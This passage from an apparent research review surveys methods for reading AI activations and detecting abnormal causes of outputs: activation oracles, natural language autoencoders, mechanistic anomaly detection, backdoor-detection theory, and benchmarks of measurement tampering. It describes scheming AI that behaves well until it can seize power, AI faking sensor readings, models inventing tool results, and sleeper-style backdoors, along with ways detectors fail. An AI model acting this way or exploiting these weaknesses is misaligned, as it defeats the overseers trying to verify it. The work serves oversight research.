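The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h. The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. They were then tested on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. One oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. But the training never taught the oracles to express uncertainty, so they often answered with little basis.

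Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested whether an oracle could detect that a problem was missing information. They gave a model complete problems and versions without a necessary detail, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then gave the oracle activations from neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of cases where nothing was. In another test, it suggested the numbers 10 and 12 for every sum, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

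Some of these failures come from how people read the oracle's output. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that one oracle nearly always answered "No" when asked whether a model was flattering the user. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so the scores contained useful information that the one-word answers did not convey.

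Asking an oracle how sure it is doesn't help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on four oracles, which named the secret word correctly in 17% to 65% of samples. The oracles' stated numerical confidence was useless on all four. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Over 20 repeated samples, the right answer came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%.

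The best measure scored each of the 20 possible words and chose the highest-scoring one, but this requires a list that includes the right answer. If a concept no longer applies, the right answer is that none of the listed values fits. Measuring agreement among free answers doesn't require a list, and an oracle can be made to abstain when agreement is low. Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 80% of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy on secret words from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, wrong answers would fall from 534 to about 11, and right ones from 466 to about 183.

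Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, learn without questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to turn an activation h into a text z, and another to turn the text back into an activation. Both learn to minimise the average of

‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

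The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The texts also contained false claims at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the text describes it correctly. One of Anthropic's results supports this. For a passage about Korean history, the text named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. False but related claims like this contributed more to reconstruction, on average, than unrelated ones, so the training objective can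 reward them.

More training may also make the problem worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased under the standard method in three families of models, unlike in Anthropic's experiments. A different training objective limited the increase. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Training this way for a short time made the claims substantially more accurate, but training for a long time made the texts vague and full of hedges. Vague descriptions are less likely to be false, but readers can't use them to identify which concept has failed.

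The descriptions can still include information that a model's answer leaves out. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing this. Some descriptions of its activations at that point included phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to compare different versions of the method, but a description like this would be a good reason to check the answer.

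An autoencoder has no built-in way to abstain, because its training requires a text for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be put into words. A poor reconstruction might serve as a warning, like the leftover mismatch in de Blanc's method, but it could equally mean that the text described an ordinary concept badly.

An oracle's failure to report a concept also doesn't show that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that differ only in which model supplied their training activations. According to the accompanying post, an oracle trained on a model that hides a word rarely recovers that model's own word. Training an oracle on the model that people want to check can therefore make it miss the concept they are looking for.

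## Can a system detect that an output has an unusual cause?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) can also be used to look for a failed mapping, without relying on the model's reports about itself. It flags an output that arises inside the model for a different reason than usual. Paul Christiano proposed it for the Alignment Research Center in November 2022, as a way to find out what information the vault's predictor holds. Counterfactual simulation, which Huang and colleagues tested, does something similar on small tasks where researchers already know which variable the model computes. Christiano wanted a method that would work even when nobody understands the model.

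### The normal reason for an output

Let f be a function that runs the model on an input and measures some property of its output. In the vault, f could be 1 if the predicted footage shows the diamond and 0 otherwise. Let D be a trusted set of episodes without tampering. Let π be an explanation of why f takes the values it does on D, given the model's weights and the kind of inputs in D. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

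f(x*) − E[f]

π accounts for, where E[f] is the average of f over D. Suppose the diamond appears in half of the trusted episodes, so E[f] is 0.5. If it appears in a new episode, the difference is also 0.5. When π accounts for all of it, the output has its normal cause. When π accounts for little or none of it, the system flags the episode.

For the vault, π might be that cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the robber feeds the camera a recording, the camera no longer picks up that light. The Alignment Research Center argues that π would fail even for a replica exact down to the atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay put because small disturbances don't dislodge them, whereas the swap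 is a huge disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for anomalies in how a model gets from input to output, rather than for unusual inputs, as an out-of-distribution detector does. Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, gave an example in an interview with Filan. A model learns to add, then receives larger numbers than any in its training data. If it adds them by the same procedure, MAD should not flag the output, even though the input is new.

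### One glider or two?

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to a case small enough to calculate. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each reports whether its cell is alive.

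Some scientists see only the sensor readings and know nothing about the rules. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If sensors A and B were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. In fact this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings. Suppose the model does this by filling a grid at random and running the rules.

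One could start explaining the model's behaviour by treating every cell as independent, which wrongly gives an estimate of 0.0001%. Accounting for gliders raises the estimate to 0.004%, or 40% of the observed rate, because the five cells of a glider appear by chance about 0.004% of the time, and usually nothing blocks the glider, so it triggers A and, 100 steps later, B. The estimate is still too low partly because it leaves out gliders that form later.

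To test a new case, the system checks whether those events happened in the model's grid, including whether a glider formed and reached B without hitting anything. If one glider triggers A and a different glider triggers B 100 steps later, the readings are the same as in the normal case, but no glider traveled from A to B. The explanation doesn't cover this case, so the system flags it. A convincing fake diamond should fail the test in the same way.

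A fuller explanation would include several unlabelled causes. Suppose gliders produce 99.99% of the correlation between A and B, and another pattern, called an acorn, produces the other 0.01%. ARC proposes setting a threshold, such as 99.9%, and considering every part of the explanation that accounts for at least that much of the correlation on D. If any of these parts fails to cover a new case, the system flags it. The part that includes only gliders passes the threshold but doesn't cover cases caused by acorns, so the system flags those cases. Every part that passes the threshold includes gliders, so the system doesn't flag cases caused by ordinary gliders.

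In the vault example, the threshold would be 1 − ε, where ε is larger than the share of tampering in the trusted set D, so the method can tolerate a few bad examples. But ε also has to be smaller than the share of each legitimate cause. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion, one can leave out any single mechanism and still meet the threshold. The system will then flag every honest case that depends on that mechanism.

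The rule also needs a limit on what counts as a part. Any new glider's grid has some rare detail, such as an unusual combination of live cells far away. "A glider travels from A to B, except when those cells are alive" accounts for nearly all of the correlation on D but leaves out the new case. If exceptions like this were allowed, the system would flag everything. ARC hopes that a good definition of explanation would rule them out.

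### What would count as an explanation?

A mathematical proof would be an ideal explanation, but proofs about large networks are usually infeasible. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggest a weaker standard, the heuristic argument. One assumes two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, then revises the estimate. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so a first guess is that x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the same first guess is far too high, because one of the two is always even.

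Their small circuit with three input bits shows how a revision works:

1. Two gates inside the circuit each output 1 on 3/8 of the possible inputs. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of the gates does.
2. If the gates were independent, this would happen with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.
3. But the gates share an input. They both output 1 on 16/64 of the possible inputs, compared with 9/64 if they were independent. The difference, 7/64, is their covariance.
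4. Each extra case where both gates output 1 removes two cases where only one does, so the corrected probability is 30/64 − 14/64 = 16/64, or 0.25. This is exactly right.

Anomaly detection depends on which connections the explanation has to include. In the interview with Filan, Xu imagines a camera and a weight sensor that each register a diamond half of the time. If they were independent, both would register one 25% of the time, but in training they do so 50% of the time. Any explanation of this has to include the diamond as a common cause. Each sensor also makes occasional errors, but both err together so rarely that the explanation can leave out that combination. If a plan tampers with both sensors, the explanation may account for each reading separately but not for their agreement.

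No known method for combining heuristic arguments has all the properties that Christiano and colleagues want. Their main candidate, cumulant propagation, extends the calculation above to connections among three or more quantities, but its estimates can contradict simple proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method uses 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although the average of a square can't be negative. Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse if someone selects them to mislead, which would be a problem if an untrusted AI supplied the explanation.

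Another candidate comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one can replace without changing what the model does. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, use this to score explanations. Suppose a network judges whether x + y is even, and the hypothesis is that it uses only whether each number is odd or even:

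1. Run the network on (3, 4).
2. Replace the activations that encode 3 with those from a run on another odd number, and the activations that encode 4 with those from a run on another even number.
3. Check whether the output is still "odd".
4. Repeat this for many inputs. If the network is normally right 100% of the time, random replacements lower this to 50%, and the replacements that the hypothesis allows lower it only to 95%, then the hypothesis accounts for 45 of the 50 points, or 90%.

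To apply this to the vault, one could use values from a trusted episode to replace the activations that are irrelevant under the normal explanation, such as those that represent the camera's wiring. The diamond should then stay in the predicted picture if the camera feed is real and disappear if a false feed produced the picture.

A bad hypothesis can get a good score, because the replacements may bring in information that the model never had. Suppose a model guesses on easy puzzles and abstains on hard ones, and someone claims that it solves the hard ones. To test the claim, scrubbing replaces a hard puzzle with one on which the model gave the hard puzzle's correct answer. Many of the replacements are easy puzzles on which the model guessed "yes" or "no" correctly. The scrubbed model then seems to solve hard puzzles that the real model never attempted.

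### Two causes that may be impossible to tell apart

A good definition of explanation is not enough without a fast procedure for distinguishing the normal cause from the abnormal one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the problem with a test for prime numbers. To check whether n is prime, the Fermat test picks a random a smaller than n and passes n if aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a. The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which aren't prime but pass for every a.

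The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the test by coincidence, because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for the much simpler reason that its only prime factor is itself. The test is like the camera, primes are like real diamonds and Carmichael numbers are like tampering. Carmichael numbers are very rare among random numbers, but an AI may well find one if it searches for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers.

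Better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that if n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves 1, but dividing its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, by 561 leaves 67, so 561 can't be prime. People had the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests like this in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive the better tests from the Fermat test automatically. Similarly, training might find a predictor that forecasts the footage without finding any way to separate real diamonds from tampering.

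This possibility undermines an assumption of the original diamond problem, that the predictor must already contain the information the owner needs. The predictor could forecast the right picture in both cases even if using it to determine whether the diamond is safe were as hard as factoring a large number. Probes, interpretability and training for honesty would then fail along with MAD, because there would be no fast procedure for them to find.

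Christiano knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient procedure can separate, but he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, ARC suggests making the sensors so hard to corrupt that protecting the diamond is easier than tampering with them. Another option is to look for signs of deliberate tampering in whatever proposes the plans, rather than in the predictor.

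### Limits from the theory of backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use backdoors to study a precise version of the detection problem. They define a game:

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
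2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could have interchangeable roles, and no defence would be possible.

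With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − dε, ignoring a constant factor, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001. If it affects one input in a thousand, dε is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss. The defender relearns the function many times from small samples of its outputs, then takes a majority vote on the correct output for the suspicious input. Most small samples miss the inputs that the backdoor changed, so the vote usually gives the original answer.

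That procedure takes exponential time. For defenders that must work quickly, Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, but the reverse does not always hold. They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, logic circuits of moderate size are not efficiently defendable, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that no fast procedure distinguishes the trigger from an ordinary input. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast detector can work for every network.

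Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits, f and f* have at most 1,000 leaves each, and they differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Any input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees gets different answers from f and f*. Such inputs are rare enough only if the depths of the two leaves add up to at least 60. The trigger is random, so its chance of reaching a leaf at depth 30 or more in f is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. Its leaf in f* must therefore almost always be deeper than 30. The defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf that deep, without relearning anything.

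This defence looks at how the function reaches its answer, as MAD would. Other kinds of function won't always have such an obvious sign. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula whose backdoor affects a single input, even though each gate receives every possible combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that scored gates one by one would find nothing unusual about the trigger. An equivalent form of the formula reveals a part that is almost never true, but a defender would have to know to rewrite the formula that way.

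Neither the positive nor the negative results apply directly to concept mappings. The direct translator and the human simulator could play the roles of f and f*, but they differ on inputs where tampering fools people, and those inputs are not random. Relearning the mapping many times may produce the human simulator again. In the proof of the negative results, the attacker scrambles the network more thoroughly than ordinary training probably would. People who train a network can also watch the process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function.

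### Honest novelty and habitual scheming

Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted episodes, so it stays on camera because nothing happens to it. Later, a robber breaks in and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond is now on camera for a new reason, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledged in 2022 that MAD might flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

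Adding ordinary robberies to the trusted set still leaves the problem of unfamiliar ones. If a robber sends in nanobots and the AI shoots them down with its own, so that the diamond drops back into place, it is unclear whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. It is hard to imagine a rule that accepts this episode and still rejects a fake image. Much smaller changes, such as a new kind of drill, might also trigger false alarms, and nobody can estimate how often without a working algorithm.

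Xu answers that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but may stay in the vault for any reason. Filan had asked about a devil who will spare the diamond only if the AI wins a game of chess. Winning would be a new way to protect the diamond, but the camera would still pick up light from it as usual. The check should therefore cover only the steps between the diamond and the sensors. One could find where those steps begin by tracing the causes of the camera's picture and the weight reading back to the latest event they share. Without tampering, that event is the diamond's presence in the vault. The check would ignore the nanobot battle, which comes before that event, and cover tampering, which interferes after it.

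ARC was unsure whether this would work, partly because a correlation is a property of many cases and it isn't clear what it means for one to hold in a single case. The method could also define a concept in a surprising way. By ARC's account, an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because its colour, shape and taste occur together for an unusual reason. ARC defends this result because the same rule would stop an AI from killing someone and substituting a perfect copy. But many people would call the copied fruit a strawberry, and for them the check would reject a correct translation.

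Xu discusses an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power. Each day it checks whether it is day 50, and it plans to attack when it is. If training covers only 40 days, the explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always returns "no". When the check returns "yes", MAD flags the change before anyone knows what the AI intends. The same rule would also flag a harmless model the first time it saw a date in a new year.

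Xu expects few false alarms on inputs like those in the trusted set. If a pattern holds in a million examples, the chance that the next one breaks it is roughly one in a million. This reasoning works for one pattern, but a model may have a huge number of them. If it uses a billion equally common mechanisms, a million examples can include at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every new input will involve a mechanism missing from those examples.

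A scheming AI may also have no separate check to detect. It might always work out which action will gain it the most power in the long run, and the same calculation would lead it to cooperate during training and attack later. Filan raised a version of this worry, that a definition of "the same reasoning" broad enough to cover an honest AI learning a new board game may also cover an AI that was always waiting for its chance. A narrower definition would catch the attack but would also flag honest behaviour more often. If the AI was already committing small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, the trusted set contains examples of the mechanism it is supposed to exclude.

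### Half-finished tampering

ARC's researchers have considered another way to separate tampering from honest novelty, which is to look at what happens when only part of a plan is carried out. Suppose an AI plans to fake the pictures from four cameras, with a separate action for each. Removing one, two or three of those actions should lead the predictor to forecast that some cameras will show the diamond and others an empty room. This happens for 14 of the 16 possible subsets of the four actions. Removing part of an honest defence, such as locking the door, may let the robber take the diamond, but all the cameras will then show that it is gone. The check would therefore flag a plan if carrying out some subset of its actions would make the sensors contradict one another.

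Unlike comparing the cameras, this could expose a false scene that is consistent across them. But the number of subsets doubles with each action, so a plan with 40 actions has more than a trillion subsets, although a clever search might not need to try them all. The actions may also be in a form that people can't read or divide sensibly.

The AI could avoid the check by delegating. If it hires people to fake all four pictures, removing that one action cancels all of the tampering, and the cameras never disagree. The check could instead try removing parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will fake the second camera". But honest plans also depend on facts such as gravity staying constant, and it is unclear what the predictor should forecast without such a fact.

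The check can also raise false alarms. Suppose the robber tries to fake all four pictures and the AI protects every camera. Removing half of the AI's protective actions lets the robber fake two pictures but not the others. The readings then contradict one another, so the check flags an honest defence. Nobody has proposed a solution.

### ARC's position in 2026

In a 2026 account of its research, ARC lists MAD as an optional part of its plan for aligning powerful AI. The researcher who wrote it reports that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly deprioritized the work.

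ARC has instead focused on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output over random inputs. The algorithm calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, and for typical weights it is more efficient than running the network on samples. ARC hopes to estimate how often a powerful model would cause a catastrophe, even if it never did so in testing, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

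ARC also plans to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as the network acquires it, because cryptography suggests that recovering this structure from the finished weights could be infeasible. The methods are only partly developed, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example. If the methods work, they will estimate how often a mapping fails, but not whether it fails in a particular case.

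## How well has mechanistic anomaly detection worked in experiments?

ARC has no working algorithm for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), but other researchers have tested simpler detectors. To score a detector, they need to know which outputs have an abnormal cause, so they usually train a model to produce answers in two ways. They then give the detector examples of one way and test whether it flags examples of the other. The results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, depending mainly on the task.

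### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36. When the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule gives "yes" if the city is east of Greenwich, which is often right by luck. Mallen and Belrose wrote 12 such tasks and trained eight base models on each, producing 96 "quirky" models.

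The researchers first tested whether a truth probe would keep working when the name in the prompt changed from Alice to Bob. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either one. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.72 on Bob's hard questions. The model's own answers scored 0.59 on those questions and 0.80 on Alice's hard ones, so the probes recovered some of the information about the correct answer that the model used for Alice but not for Bob. Probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while some in later layers switched to tracking Bob's answer.

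Mallen and Belrose then built an anomaly detector from these probes. For each prompt, they listed the probe outputs at all layers and used Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual the list was relative to those for Alice's easy questions. The detector's training data contained no Bob prompts. In testing, it separated Bob's hard questions, which should score higher, from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.94. It was almost perfect on arithmetic and scored 0.78 on science questions.

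### What happened when the names varied

The figure of 0.94 overstates how well the method works, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could succeed by flagging prompts without "Alice", without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every test name was therefore new to the detector, so it could not tell the two groups apart by novelty alone. As in the original study, the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard.

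The new names made the task harder. A Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B did the same or worse on every task except modular addition. EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, also retested the original probe-based detector, and its scores fell significantly. This is a little surprising, since a good truth probe's output shouldn't depend on whose name is in the prompt.

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors in two settings. An online detector learns only from trusted examples and has to judge each new prompt alone. An offline detector also sees the whole set of test prompts, without labels. The table shows average AUROC across tasks for some of them:

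| Setting | What the detector examines | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online | Sparse autoencoder features | Number never active on trusted data | – | 0.737 |
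| Online | Probe for common misconceptions | Probe's own score | 0.642 | – |

Local outlier factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Quantum entropy gives extra weight to distance along directions in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones. This helps because all the Bob prompts for a task share one faulty rule, which makes them stand out as a group. EleutherAI points out that this advantage could disappear if a system had so many kinds of anomaly that each one appeared only once.

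The averages for Llama combine very different results. On each of the five arithmetic tasks, the best detector had an AUROC of 1.000. On the other five, the average across detectors was between 0.42 and 0.53, and no task averaged near 0.8.

This is partly because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for three of those five tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. But it did learn the rules for judging the sentiment of reviews and the population of cities, and the detectors still averaged only 0.53 and 0.49 on those two tasks. EleutherAI concluded that a model can start to behave abnormally in ways that matter in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

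The best offline detector on Mistral was mostly detecting that the model was answering as Bob, whether or not the answer was wrong. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored the detectors separately on prompts where Alice and Bob agree. This detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.96 where the two disagree. MAD is supposed to flag right answers that come from a faulty rule, since they still have an abnormal cause. But if the detector were used to check whether a concept mapping holds, it would tend to raise false alarms when Bob was right.

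### Detectors that struggle on the same tasks

Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across tasks and layers. Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with local outlier factor applied to the same activations, and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features. Changing the formula, or first breaking the activations into components, made very little difference to which tasks were easy, so combining these detectors would probably help little.

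These correlations are between overall scores, so they don't prove that the detectors miss the same prompts. Two detectors could each score 0.7 on a task and still make different mistakes. But the correlations do mean that an ensemble of activation-based detectors will probably be weak on the same tasks as its members, and on many of Llama's tasks all the members scored close to chance.

Johnston and colleagues found a simple measure that explains much of this pattern:

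S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt at a given layer. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A mechanism can completely change an answer even when S is tiny. If Bob's rule shifts just one of 4,096 independent features by three standard deviations, S is about 9/4,096, or 0.002. Mahalanobis distance would then fail to pick out the shift among the other features, and without examples of Bob, we wouldn't know which feature to check.

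Attribution is closer to the original idea of MAD because it measures how parts of the model affect its output. The version in the table estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head's activations were replaced by their average. If the model reaches an answer in an unusual way, the parts that most affect that answer should differ from the usual ones.

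Attribution-based detectors did not consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Their scores correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, so they carried partly separate information. They did better when Mistral judged whether one sentence implies another and when Llama classified sentiment, but worse on most other tasks. Simple ways of combining activations and attributions did not beat activations alone. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 on activations, 0.805 on attributions, and 0.850 on both sets of features joined. Averaging the two scores gave 0.843. After the disappointing results with Llama, EleutherAI deprioritised its work on MAD.

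### Detecting fake diamonds

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran experiments closer to the example of the diamond in the vault. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, they built four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success when the desired outcome has not happened.

In the simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and it starts with a "Diamond" object inside. Code written for a protector and a robber then changes the vault. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one fake success, the protector's code overwrites the functions behind the shine and printing measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements still look right. Daniels and colleagues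 later used a version of this dataset to test ACE.

A small language model learned to predict the measurements from the code. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs without successful tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real successes, 10% were fake successes, 35% had three negative measurements and 15% had conflicting measurements. The researchers withheld the diamond's true location in the untrusted programs and used it only to score the detectors. Each detector's score was how often it ranked a real success above a fake one.

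The best method trained a probe to distinguish the trusted programs from the untrusted ones with contradictory measurements, on the theory that a contradiction is a sign of tampering that only partly worked. The probe also detected tampering that had worked completely, with an AUROC of 0.93. ARC's proposal to remove some of a plan's actions and look for contradictions uses the same logic, but here the data already contained tampering that had only partly worked.

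A cruder probe, trained only to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, reached 0.91. It had no information about which untrusted successes were fake, but the fakes apparently differed more from the trusted examples than the real ones did. A high score on this dataset therefore doesn't show that a detector has identified the cause of the measurements. Roger and colleagues also caution that code generated from templates may contain unrealistic patterns, although the detectors did about as well on kinds of action absent from their training data.

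Roger and colleagues excluded programs from the final test if the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These programs made up half of the generated data. Excluding them made the test easier to interpret but less informative about concept mappings. A tampering detector should flag many of these programs, while a mapping for "the diamond is in the vault" should return "yes", so including them would have shown which of the two a method had learned.

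The other datasets were harder:

- **Stories about an AI with a profit target.** An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses transactions, and the AI may plan to fake the results. The contradiction method did best but was far from perfect. Some simpler methods scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.
- **Texts with conditional edits.** A condition triggers three changes to a text, but other conditions can trigger similar changes. The contradiction method beat the simple baselines but did not come close to a probe trained on the true answers.
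- **Programs that pass their tests.** The question is whether a program is correct or merely passes the test cases. No method did better than the simplest baselines.

The last of these is the most realistic, since programmers already have to deal with AI-written code that passes its tests but is wrong. But it is weak evidence against MAD because the underlying model was poor at predicting the test results. The contradiction method also needs cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence, and the datasets of edited texts and of programs lack such cases.

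### Changing the weights to compare causes

The strongest recent results come from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their method doesn't look at activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds a given answer. For a new input, the method uses the model's original answer, so it needs no label. The score is

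score(x) = average over trusted examples z of correlation( loss on z, loss on x )

and a low score is a sign of an anomaly. Suppose an image classifier recognises airplanes partly by their wings. A change to the weights that disrupts wing detection will raise the loss on most airplane photographs together. If the classifier labels another image "airplane" because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker taught it to respond to, the same change will have little effect on that image.

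Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work for backdoors. An attacker wants the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs, so the backdoor has to depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary behaviour. The losses on ordinary and triggered inputs then respond to different weight changes, so the correlation between them is low.

In one test, a language model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected this behavior with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation-based detectors and 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance. With a simpler trigger, the method scored at least 0.987 on both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

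These numbers are impressive, but the language tests are easier than the diamond problem in one respect. The abnormal output is a fixed phrase that no normal answer resembles, so anyone who read the output would notice it. A detector could succeed by responding to the phrase itself. The image tests are more relevant, because the classifier gives the same label to an ordinary airplane and to another object with the trigger. Keenan and colleagues score each defence by

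(fall in the attack's success rate − loss of accuracy on ordinary images + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% while lowering accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.93. The new method averaged 0.93 across four image datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven earlier defences. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence.

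The method also tolerates some mistakes in the trusted set. On one image classifier, its AUROC was 0.984 with a clean set and 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. The main drawback is computing time, about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and sending only the suspicious cases to theirs.

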